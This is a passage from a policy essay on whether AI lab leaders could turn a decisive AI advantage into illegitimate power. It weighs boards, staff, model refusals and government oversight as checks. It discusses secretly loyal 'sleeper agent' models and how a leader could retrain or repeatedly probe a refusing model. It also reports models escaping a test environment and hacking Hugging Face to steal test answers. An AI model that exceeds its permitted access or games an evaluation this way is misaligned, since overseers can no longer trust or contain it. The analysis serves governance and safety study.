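The promise stands, but it is hard to imagine anyone enforcing it. A duty to publish a principle is weaker than a duty to act on it, and OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI would also judge whether a rival was aligned and cautious enough, and whether that rival was really ahead. In June 2026 Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" was likely if progress continued for only another year or two. Anyone who believed him, and who considered Anthropic careful, could argue that the two-year condition had already been met. But as long as the leading labs are only months apart, OpenAI could nearly always answer that it is just as close, so no other project is getting there first.

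The promise also applies only when someone else is ahead, so it doesn't cover the case where OpenAI itself has a decisive advantage. In that case, the Charter would still require OpenAI to benefit everyone, but it wouldn't require OpenAI to hand anything over, and it doesn't name a recipient.

Two other provisions used to deal more directly with the arrival of AGI. The first was that the nonprofit would govern AGI once OpenAI had built it. Not For Private Gain lists this among the provisions lost in the restructuring, although the nonprofit still appoints the company's directors. The second was a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its main early backer, that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), who traced the clause's wording over the years, noticed that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published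 his principles. Losing the clause may not be bad for sharing power, since OpenAI can no longer shut out a partner by declaring that it has AGI. But OpenAI now has fewer settled plans for the arrival of AGI than it once did.

Some evidence points the other way. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. When Musk's lawsuit came to trial in 2026, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay. Not For Private Gain (2026) took this as limited evidence that the nonprofit was trying to do its job. But delaying a model's release is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up control of the model, and a lab could use an unreleased model to gain an advantage.

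### Amodei

Amodei has talked more than any other lab leader about the danger posed by people in his position. In a CBS interview in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, according to Fortune (2025). He added that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranked those who might use AI to seize power: the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with competitive AI, then other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He admitted that it was awkward to include AI companies as the head of one. He wrote that they have the data centres, models and expertise, and that some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. In his view, they mainly lack a state's legitimacy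 and infrastructure, so most of what they would need to do to take over would be illegal or at least very suspicious. But he said they could, for example, use their products to brainwash their customers.

He doubted that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, could cope with this. He thought it might help if companies publicly promised, for example, not to build or stockpile military hardware privately, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without answering to anyone, and not to use their products for propaganda in their own favour.

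Those commitments would address several ways a lab's leaders could use a decisive advantage. The second is probably the most useful, since a chief executive planning a coup would need to run many copies of the model without others knowing why. But Amodei offered these as ideas for the industry and didn't pledge Anthropic to them in that passage.

He does not object to every decisive advantage. In the same essay, he wanted the United States and its democratic allies to become strong enough in AI to contain autocracies, and worried that the current leader might gain a lead that others couldn't close. He therefore wanted to make sure that the leader wasn't an authoritarian country, and to put firm limits on what democracies may do with AI to their own citizens. He would prefer that a group of democracies hold overwhelming power, with restraints on each member. He sees a company's role as that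 of a supplier that the public should watch carefully.

In June, Amodei proposed a legal check in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing AI models to aircraft, which a regulator must approve. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. He wrote that AI might soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He cited America's Gilded Age and the British East India Company as examples of companies coming to control or resemble states.

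Anthropic's chief executive deserves credit for asking for a law that could stop his own products, particularly as the company planned to spend substantial sums supporting it. Asking for it wasn't pure sacrifice, since heavy testing would also burden smaller competitors. The bigger weakness is that the regulator could block only deployment. A lab with a decisive advantage might not want to release its best model at all, and the veto would then not constrain it.

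Interviewers repeatedly asked why the government shouldn't take over. In June, Amodei said that governments had built or helped to build almost every earlier major technology, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*. He said AI was the first revolutionary technology to come mainly from private companies, and that he wouldn't have chosen that. In September he told CBS that it had "always been very strange" for a private company to be building AI, and that the government and the public needed a stake, in a clip posted by Rupar (2026). But he preferred joint governance to sole government control, according to Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*.

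This position has been steady, and some of Anthropic's conduct fits it. Fortune (2026) reported that earlier in the year the company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and that President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop working with it. But in June the Council on Foreign Relations noted reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency to carry out offensive cyber operations. Amodei seems willing to let a government use very powerful AI, even to attack, as long as Anthropic keeps some say over how.

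### The claim about the only private company

In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that he had heard from several people he trusted that Amodei had said Anthropic could one day be "the only private company in the world". Baker took the remark as a sign of a "maximalist" vision in which Anthropic and the US government alone would decide who could use superintelligence.

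Anthropic denied it. Amodei, who rarely posts on X, wrote a long reply there defending the company's approach to regulation and its willingness to talk about AI's risks, according to Fortune (2026).

Baker's claim is second-hand at best, from people he didn't name, and he made it on a podcast co-hosted by David Sacks, a former Trump official and a critic of Anthropic. Even if Amodei did say something like it, he could have meant it as a boast, a joke or a warning. Someone who believes AI will do most work could expect one AI company to outcompete everyone else and be horrified by the idea. The claim is therefore weak evidence of what Amodei wants.

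Whether or not Baker's sources are reliable, "joint governance" by one lab and one government would count as joint control but might look to everyone else much like the arrangement Baker described. Amodei's proposals for outside testers and a coalition of democracies would bring in more parties, but the value of his preference for sharing depends on whether those parties would have any real power.

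### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, linked the news to Amodei's September call for a slowdown, the same month he told CBS News that "We need to slow down". The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its makers intend. Amodei wrote that no accident or security breach had prompted the delay.

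Amodei called the six-week pause in pretraining very substantial, given that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the pause would give up nearly half of it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better ones. This step is small, but it is the most relevant to how a lab would handle a decisive advantage, because Anthropic briefly gives up the private use of a model that nobody outside the company has.

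The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The sacrifice may still have been sincere, but it was also partly in Anthropic's interest, since better security makes it harder for a competitor to steal the model.

Amodei proposed in the same essay that the law should do some of this for every lab. He wanted evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access, and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These would partly fix the weakness in his June proposal, because they would cover what a lab does before it releases anything. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. September's White House accord only encouraged similar steps. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"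 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Amodei still rejects a full pause, because he thinks it would be impossible to achieve and would let authoritarian states go first. He wrote that he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His strategy is a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and competition for staff and customers pushes other labs to copy them. He admits that this works better when Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

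Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence as well as to the top, and that others follow it in both races. He thought Anthropic sometimes did the right thing when that put it at a disadvantage and sometimes didn't, and that it was often hard to tell when the company had a real choice. The strategy also gives Amodei a standing reason to keep whatever lead he has, because if Anthropic makes everyone else safer by leading, handing over the lead can always look irresponsible.

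### Hassabis and DeepMind's bid for independence

In 2017 Musk feared that Hassabis would become a dictator. At the time, Hassabis was trying to stop anyone, or at least Google, from getting that much control. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more autonomy. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* (*Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, 2021) that they had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure normally used by nonprofits. They reasoned that a single company shouldn't control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. An independent board would have overseen the AI. Google ended the talks in 2021.

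This is one of the few cases in which a lab's leaders tried to change who would hold the power before they had it. They kept trying for years, at the risk of damaging their relationship with Google, which funded their research. The plan would have taken power from Google's executives, but it is not clear that it would have taken any from DeepMind's. The founders would still have run the laboratory, overseen by a board they had designed instead of by a demanding owner. Only an actual board veto against Hassabis would show whether the founders cared more about oversight or about independence from Google.

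The attempt failed. Google had the money and the computers, so it didn't have to agree, and Hassabis stayed. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group and put him in charge of the combined group. Google, rather than Hassabis, might therefore decide how to use a decisive advantage.

Of the four leaders, Demis Hassabis has made the most international public proposals. In early 2025 he called for a research collaboration on AGI modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor unsafe projects. He also wanted a body above both, something like a technical United Nations, in which many countries would help decide how to use such systems. No such body exists to which he could hand Google's models. In the same period he co-wrote the announcement in which Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons,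 arguing that democracies should lead in AI. He and his co-founders had made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google.

### Whether they would still mean it

Sutskever and Brockman expected Musk's intentions to change as AGI came closer, though they did not accuse him of lying about them. The main problem with all the evidence about lab leaders is that intentions can change in this way, and the companies' histories support this concern. OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*), and Google's pledge on weapons lasted about seven years. In each case the people involved had a reason that seemed good to them, usually competition or the need for money. A lab about to overtake every government on Earth would have stronger reasons than these to change course.

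Lab leaders' public statements carry some weight because other people rely on them. Amodei has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice Anthropic was known for. He would lose some of them if he abandoned what he had told them, and Altman would have to explain himself to staff who had read his principles. Leaders therefore have a reason to keep their promises as long as they need their staff, but that reason weakens if models can do most of their staff's work.

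Every sacrifice so far has also been small compared with the one in question. A lab that delays a model by six weeks can still train it afterwards. Anthropic lost its federal customers over the Pentagon's terms but went on growing without them. A leader who gave up a decisive strategic advantage would give up the ability to cure diseases, stop a war or prevent a rival from building something terrible, and might never get it back. People who reliably make small sacrifices may still refuse this one, though the stakes might sober some who refused the small ones.

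The leaders have also made all their decisions with rivals close behind them and while subject to a much more powerful government. These pressures can make a selfish leader look cooperative, since defying the government or the public would be foolish, but they can also make a well-meaning leader look greedy, since Amodei and Altman both believe that falling behind would leave the future to somebody worse. Nobody knows how any of these four people would behave with a decisive advantage, which would remove both pressures.

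None of the four has argued for leaving a government in sole charge or said that a lab should rule. Altman's remark about a government project is the nearest any of them has come to the first position. In practice, they have all sought to stay involved: Musk with a quarter of the votes, Altman with "a voice", Amodei as one party to joint governance, and Hassabis at the head of a laboratory with an independent board. Much is uncertain, but this record suggests that their most likely first move would be to offer the government a partnership. They would keep running the models, and so hold the advantage, while they negotiated.

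## Whether a company's rules, staff and models could restrain its leaders

If a lab's leaders kept running their models while they negotiated with a government, others inside the company would have the first chance to stop them from misusing the advantage. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, employees can resign or speak out, and a model can refuse an order. The table gives rough judgements of how these checks would work against a determined leader.

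| Check | Who can use it | How fast | Can the leader remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal by the board | A majority of directors | A day, once they know there is a problem | Not alone at OpenAI or Anthropic; yes at Meta and probably at xAI |
| Veto on releases | OpenAI's safety committee | Before a release | Not alone, but a leader can avoid it by keeping the model private |
| Mass resignation | Hundreds of employees together | Days | Yes, once AI can do their work |
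| Speaking out | Any employee who knows | Hours | Partly, by letting fewer people know |
| Refusal by the model | The model | Immediately | Yes, by retraining it or using a version without the rule |

### Boards and owners

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, attributes his return to a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and notes that most of the directors who had dismissed him then left.

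Fortune (2026) wrote that the board had reportedly acted partly over safety, while an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but still lost, because nearly all the staff would have left without him. The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board could stop leaders from seizing power, since the board's public explanation was vague. Directors who could show the staff evidence of such a plan might have kept many of them.

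OpenAI has since changed its structure. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns only 26% of the business, but it can appoint and remove every director. An internal group assesses the risks of each new model, and chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. If they approve it, the release goes ahead unless the foundation's safety committee halts it.

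Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who doubted in 2014 that one team could outcompete the world, became a foundation director in September 2026. He can observe the company's board but can't vote on it. These appointments should make the foundation more independent of the company, but the committee can still veto only releases.

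Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, divides voting control between a trust and its co-founders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors.

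Public shareholders therefore have almost no say. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that public shareholders generally can't affect any outcome, "regardless of how they vote". The founders do restrain one another a little. If most of them can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, so while all seven remain, Dario Amodei needs three others to agree with him to control its vote. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

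The four directors chosen by the trust could dismiss Amodei, who confirmed in June that he can be fired, and he couldn't dismiss them. On paper, this is a real check, but whether anyone would use it depends on the trustees, who choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The founders helped to pick the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer who spoke to Stokel-Walker, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

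The trustees in October were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may matter less for restraining leaders than for judging whether a model is safe. Trustees don't need to understand neural networks to recognise a power grab, though they would need someone to tell them about it.

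The trust is also less independent of the company than it looks. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees who can go on to senior jobs at the company have some reason not to make enemies there, though nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee.

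Empty seats weaken the trust further. In early October, it had filled only three of its four board seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the LessWrong user loops (2026). Shareholders had chosen the other three directors, including Amodei and his sister Daniela. The charter then in force let Amodei, as chief executive, break ties. Unless another rule barred him from voting on his own dismissal, the trust's directors couldn't have removed him without winning over one of the others.

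*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the company's filing, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The board has a safety and risk committee, which in October had two members, the head of the drugmaker Novartis and a former Trump White House official (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*). But Frazier said he hadn't seen any explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model. If leaders don't need the directors' approval, they can withhold information from them without breaking a rule.

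Mowshowitz also read the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees agree. Employees hold their own class of shares, which carries votes on a few matters. This gives Anthropic's staff an unusual formal veto over an attempt by the founders to escape the trust's control. The veto would be weaker if AI replaced most of the employees, because the founders would then have to persuade only the few they had chosen to keep.

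Meta's board could hardly restrain Mark Zuckerberg. Weinberg and Pau reported that he controls more than half the votes with less than 15% of the shares, so he can replace directors who oppose him. SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before its stock market listing in June. Musk once told OpenAI's other founders that a quarter of the votes on a large board would be enough for him.

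Founder control can protect a lab's decision to pause training or turn down a government contract. Such decisions cost investors money, and investors with enough votes could block them. Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after it listed, and its new shareholders could not vote the decision down. The same protection would help founders who wanted to keep a decisive advantage for themselves. Anthropic's trust is meant to guard against this, but Meta's shareholders would have to rely on Zuckerberg to restrain himself.

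Big outside investors have more leverage as suppliers than as owners. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Zinner notes that Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. There is no sign that any supplier has used these rights to influence the company. Still, a lab that runs its models on suppliers' machines would need their continued cooperation unless it got its own machines first.

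### What staff can do

The 2023 revolt at OpenAI, in which employees' threat to leave outweighed the directors' votes, is the best evidence that employees can overpower a lab's formal rules. Fortune reported that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

But the staff used their power to bring the leader back. They could also support a leader with a decisive advantage, particularly one who was popular, had made them rich and told them that a worse rival was close behind. Mass resignation also requires hundreds of people to agree within days on what is happening and what to do about it. It restrains a leader only from doing things that most of the staff know about and dislike.

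Speaking out takes only one person. Suppose 50 employees have to know about a secret plan, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If AI does most of the work and only five people need to know, the chance falls to 23%. Those five would also be the people the leader trusted most, so the true figure would probably be lower.

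The July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier" was the largest collective action by lab employees since 2023. It came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. The petition had 1,224 signatures by Mowshowitz's count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the text. The signers warned that AI research done by AI could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted the government to help prepare to slow that research, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

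The signers were a small part of the workforce. Mowshowitz quotes an early count, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Number who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 10% | 546 |
| OpenAI | About 3% | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | About 2% | 199 |

These percentages understate the signers' importance, because the signers included people whom a lab would struggle to replace, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several of Anthropic's founders. A substantial number came from Meta. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing, so the lab whose owner has the most control over its board also showed the least sign of organised staff. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signers didn't give their names publicly. Some may value their privacy, but if others feared their employer's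 reaction to so mild a request, they would find it much harder to expose a crime.

Amodei signed the petition, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape it, according to Axios. Employees had threatened their company in 2023, but in 2026 they asked the government for something their company also said it wanted, so the petition did not set them against their leaders.

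The signers went to the government because they didn't think they could solve the problem inside one lab. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view that AI may soon have to slow down but that no lab can risk doing it alone. Employees who forced their own lab to stop would fear helping a less careful competitor. Agreeing on a slowdown with the competitor's employees would also be hard. Geoff Penington, a signer from OpenAI, mentioned antitrust law among the obstacles. Another, Jason Wolfe, wanted the labs to disclose more about how they use models internally, since the public can't make democratic decisions without that information.

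If a lab had a decisive strategic advantage, its staff would largely stop fearing that they might help a competitor. With no rival close behind, they could insist on caution without giving up the lead, and their leverage would be most useful then. But a lab would probably reach that position by automating its own research, which would also make its researchers much easier to do without.

### Why that leverage may disappear

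Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. Davidson gave an example in an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. After a military coup in Ghana, discontent spread so widely that the officers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government, because they couldn't run the country without the cooperation of people who didn't want them in charge. With sufficiently capable AI, the officers might have replaced those people.

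The first of three risk factors in the Forethought report is an AI workforce that is loyal to one person or a small group. This can begin without a plot. In one of the report's scenarios, a lab builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. The lab ends up with a workforce that will do things its old engineers would have refused.

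Second, a model could be secretly loyal to one person while seeming to serve the company and the law. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought thinks that the leaders of AI projects are the most likely source of secret loyalties, and that a regulator with much weaker technology than the lab's might be unable to find them. Such loyalties would also mislead any remaining employees who wanted to keep watch.

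The third is exclusive access. Executives might reserve the strongest model for themselves, perhaps citing security or efficiency. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, if such systems existed and were about as efficient as the brain. Employees, directors and officials would then be trying to restrain executives who had far more expert help than all of them combined.

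According to the report, all this requires AI much more capable than the systems of 2025. In late 2026 the best public models still fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee, so labs still needed their staff. But AI was already taking over some of their work. Anthropic reported in June that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan 2026). Staff lose influence once a lab can carry on without those who object, even if it still needs the others.

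### What Forethought advises labs to do

Forethought wants developers to put rules against helping with coups in their contracts with governments and in their model specifications, which are written accounts of how a lab's models should behave and whom they should obey or refuse. It says models that do AI research should refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty. It also wants several independent groups to test whether models follow these rules, and auditors to search for secret loyalties in the models, their training data and the code that trains them.

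The other recommendations are that labs tell outsiders what their models can do, what rules they follow and how the company is using its computing power. Labs should also give several independent parties access to their strongest capabilities, so that no small group has them to itself. Their security should prevent unauthorised use of models without safeguards, even by senior executives.

That last measure is probably the most useful inside a lab. Most corporate security protects a company against outsiders and junior staff, but not against its chief executive. Under this measure, a chief executive who wanted an unrestricted model would have to persuade a second person to grant access. That person would need to be hard to dismiss, or the chief executive could appoint someone more cooperative.

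Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but gives several reasons to put them in place anyway. A leader can't single-handedly cancel government oversight or contract terms that technical controls enforce. Other safeguards are harder to abolish if they work well and most people in the company understand why they exist. Also, many leaders may never think of seizing power unless an easy opportunity arises.

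This last reason is the most persuasive, because it applies even if today's leaders aren't secretly planning anything. Their intentions could change, as Brockman and Sutskever feared Musk's would. A safeguard adopted early could keep a leader from acting on such a change unless several other people noticed and agreed to it.

Forethought adds that even powerful leaders have a selfish reason to support such rules, since none of them can be sure of ending up in charge. This reason no longer applies to a leader who has a decisive advantage and knows they would win, so labs need to adopt the rules while they are still close together.

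### Whether a model would refuse

If AI replaces a lab's staff, the obvious remedy is to train it to refuse orders that staff would have refused on moral grounds. Anthropic calls its model specification a constitution. The version published in January 2026 tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It compares this to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. Helping with the most extreme attempts to seize control of society is one of the few things Claude must never do, however good the argument for it seems. In less extreme cases, Claude should consider whether the people seeking power are using fair methods and acting openly, and whether courts, elections or a free press can still check them.

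OpenAI's late-2025 Model Spec was less direct. It ruled out using the company's models, wherever OpenAI deployed them, for mass surveillance, undermining human autonomy or eroding participation in civic life. A coup would surely break these limits, but a plain instruction to refuse OpenAI's own leaders would leave less room for argument.

A model that obeyed such a rule could be a better check than human employees in some ways. It would be present at every step of the work, and a leader couldn't sway it with shares or threats to family. If every copy refused, a leader who had dismissed the staff would have nobody left to carry out the plan.

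A leader who wanted AI models to obey an illegal order, though, would have to change only one model and then copy it a million times. A commander who gives such an order to a thousand soldiers has to overcome each soldier's conscience, and some may refuse. Executives and their staff decide how to train Claude, and Anthropic's trustees have no authority over those decisions. The January constitution covers only the general models that Anthropic offers widely, and the company also has specialised models that don't fully follow it.

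Anthropic could not easily fix this by telling Claude to resist. The constitution allows Claude to decline a task openly, but asks it not to use deception or sabotage to stop the company from correcting, retraining or shutting it down. If Claude has strong evidence of extreme misconduct by the company, it should stop helping, but it still shouldn't resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic has a good reason for this restriction: nobody can yet be sure that a model's values are sound, and a model that fought off retraining whenever it disapproved of its makers could be very dangerous if its judgement were bad. As a result, though, a leader who controls the training can replace a model that refuses with one that doesn't.

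For now, someone on the staff would have to help with that retraining, and might object or tell others. The rule becomes weaker once models can train their successors without much human help, because it then depends on the current model refusing to train a more obedient one. This is why Forethought wants research models in particular to have such rules.

Models also don't always do what their makers want. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. These incidents show that a lab can't assume its models will stay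 within limits, even in a test it set up itself, although the models weren't helping anyone seize power.

A model that refuses most but not all improper requests would be especially vulnerable to a leader inside the lab. If it refuses an improper request 99% of the time, a leader who can try 100 approaches in private, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance that at least one will work. An ordinary customer who tried this might lose their account, but a chief executive could perhaps switch off the monitoring.

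One of the two models at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, so a veto on releases would not have applied to it. OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access. Nolan also reported that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed OpenAI's "critical" risk threshold, at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI, which wrote that rule and judges whether it applies, had not confirmed whether the threshold was crossed.

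Even if a model perfectly obeyed a well-written rule against illegitimate power, a lab could still become dominant by selling useful things to willing customers. Claude might refuse to help Anthropic's leaders overthrow a government, but it would have no obvious reason to refuse to improve a product, cut its price or design a better data centre. Each request would be lawful and most would do some good. The model would have done most of the work of making the lab dominant by the time the lab's size threatened everyone else.

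## Whether a government would leave the decision to the lab

A lab's leaders could spend months negotiating a partnership with the government only if the government let them. American officials have several ways to stop or punish a company, and in 2026 they used some of these on Anthropic. But to stop a lab from gaining a decisive advantage, they would have to find out about it while the government was still stronger than the lab.

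### Whether officials would know

Internal deployment means using a model inside the lab, before or without releasing it to the public. Some of it is unavoidable, since staff have to test a model before release. But a lab can also keep a model internal for months and use it for AI research, hacking or company strategy, without needing customers or announcing a product.

In a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, predicted that the first lab with AGI would by default keep it secret for months while using it to build something better. Only the leadership, the security staff and a few research teams would know what it could do. He thought this secrecy would make the lab more likely to lose control of the AI, because most of the world's experts couldn't check the lab's safety work. He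 also thought it would give a handful of people enormous power without anyone else knowing.

Openness is also risky, since a lab that announces a breakthrough shows its rivals that it is possible and tells spies where to look. That is a good reason to keep the technical details secret, but not to hide the model from officials with security clearances.

State laws now require some disclosure. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public doesn't see these summaries. Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New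 York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

SB 53 could easily fail to cover leaders who were using a model to gain power. It applies only to risks of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from certain causes, such as help with making biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Those causes include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that the leaders supervised closely might not count. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about six and a half minutes of Anthropic's revenue at $81 billion a year.

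Quarterly summaries may also come too late. If a lab starts using a much better model the day after it submits a summary, officials might hear nothing about the model for three months. If capability doubles every month, the lab could by then be using a model eight times as capable as the one in the last summary.

The federal government has mostly relied on cooperation. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of powerful models to report safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His own order of June 2026 rejects licensing and sets up a voluntary 30-day process for giving the government access to a model before release. Like the veto held by OpenAI's safety committee, this process doesn't cover a model that stays inside the lab.

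Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who now heads a research centre at Georgetown University, called the laws in California, New York and Illinois a good first step. But in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* she argued against making public release the main checkpoint, because companies in a hurry to launch would rush any test that delayed them. She wanted the most capable models inside each company assessed regularly, perhaps every quarter. Amodei's November proposal for evaluators with employee-like access would go further, since the evaluators would be there all the time.

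Officials could also simply ask the labs to keep them informed. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025) imagines "a couple of guys" visiting each leading lab to say that their bosses would like to follow its progress, and that nobody wants the spectacle of involving Congress. The labs would probably agree, because existing laws on military technology are broad enough to make refusal risky. Something similar was apparently happening by mid-2026. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives believed officials expected early access to advanced models and regular consultation before major launches.

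This is probably the government's best source of information, but it depends on what the lab chooses to show. Officials who visit every month would notice if research sped up generally, but they could miss one model that only a dozen people were allowed to use.

### What the law lets a president do

If officials did find out, American law would give them many ways to restrict the lab but no obvious way to take it over.

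| Power | What officials can do | What the lab keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Put defence orders ahead of other customers' and demand information | Ownership and daily control |
| Export controls | Forbid access by foreigners, including those in the United States | The weights, and use by American staff |
| Procurement | Shut the company out of government contracts and supply chains | Its private customers and the right to refuse |
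| Classification | Limit who may see or work on government secrets | Research done without government money or information |
| Seizure | Take possession of the company's property | Very little, but the president needs a law |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them first. The president could use it to get the military a model that the lab already sells. It is much less clear that the president could make the lab train a new version without its safeguards, since this would mean ordering a product that doesn't exist. The original act also let the government requisition equipment and materials, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

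Classification applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls. If a lab works on secret contracts, many of its own engineers may not be allowed to see the results. But officials can't simply classify research that a company did by itself. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design no matter who worked it out. Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI.

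The main limit on outright seizure comes from the Supreme Court's ruling in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to do this. No law authorised the seizure, Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947, and being commander-in-chief didn't entitle him to run private industry at home.

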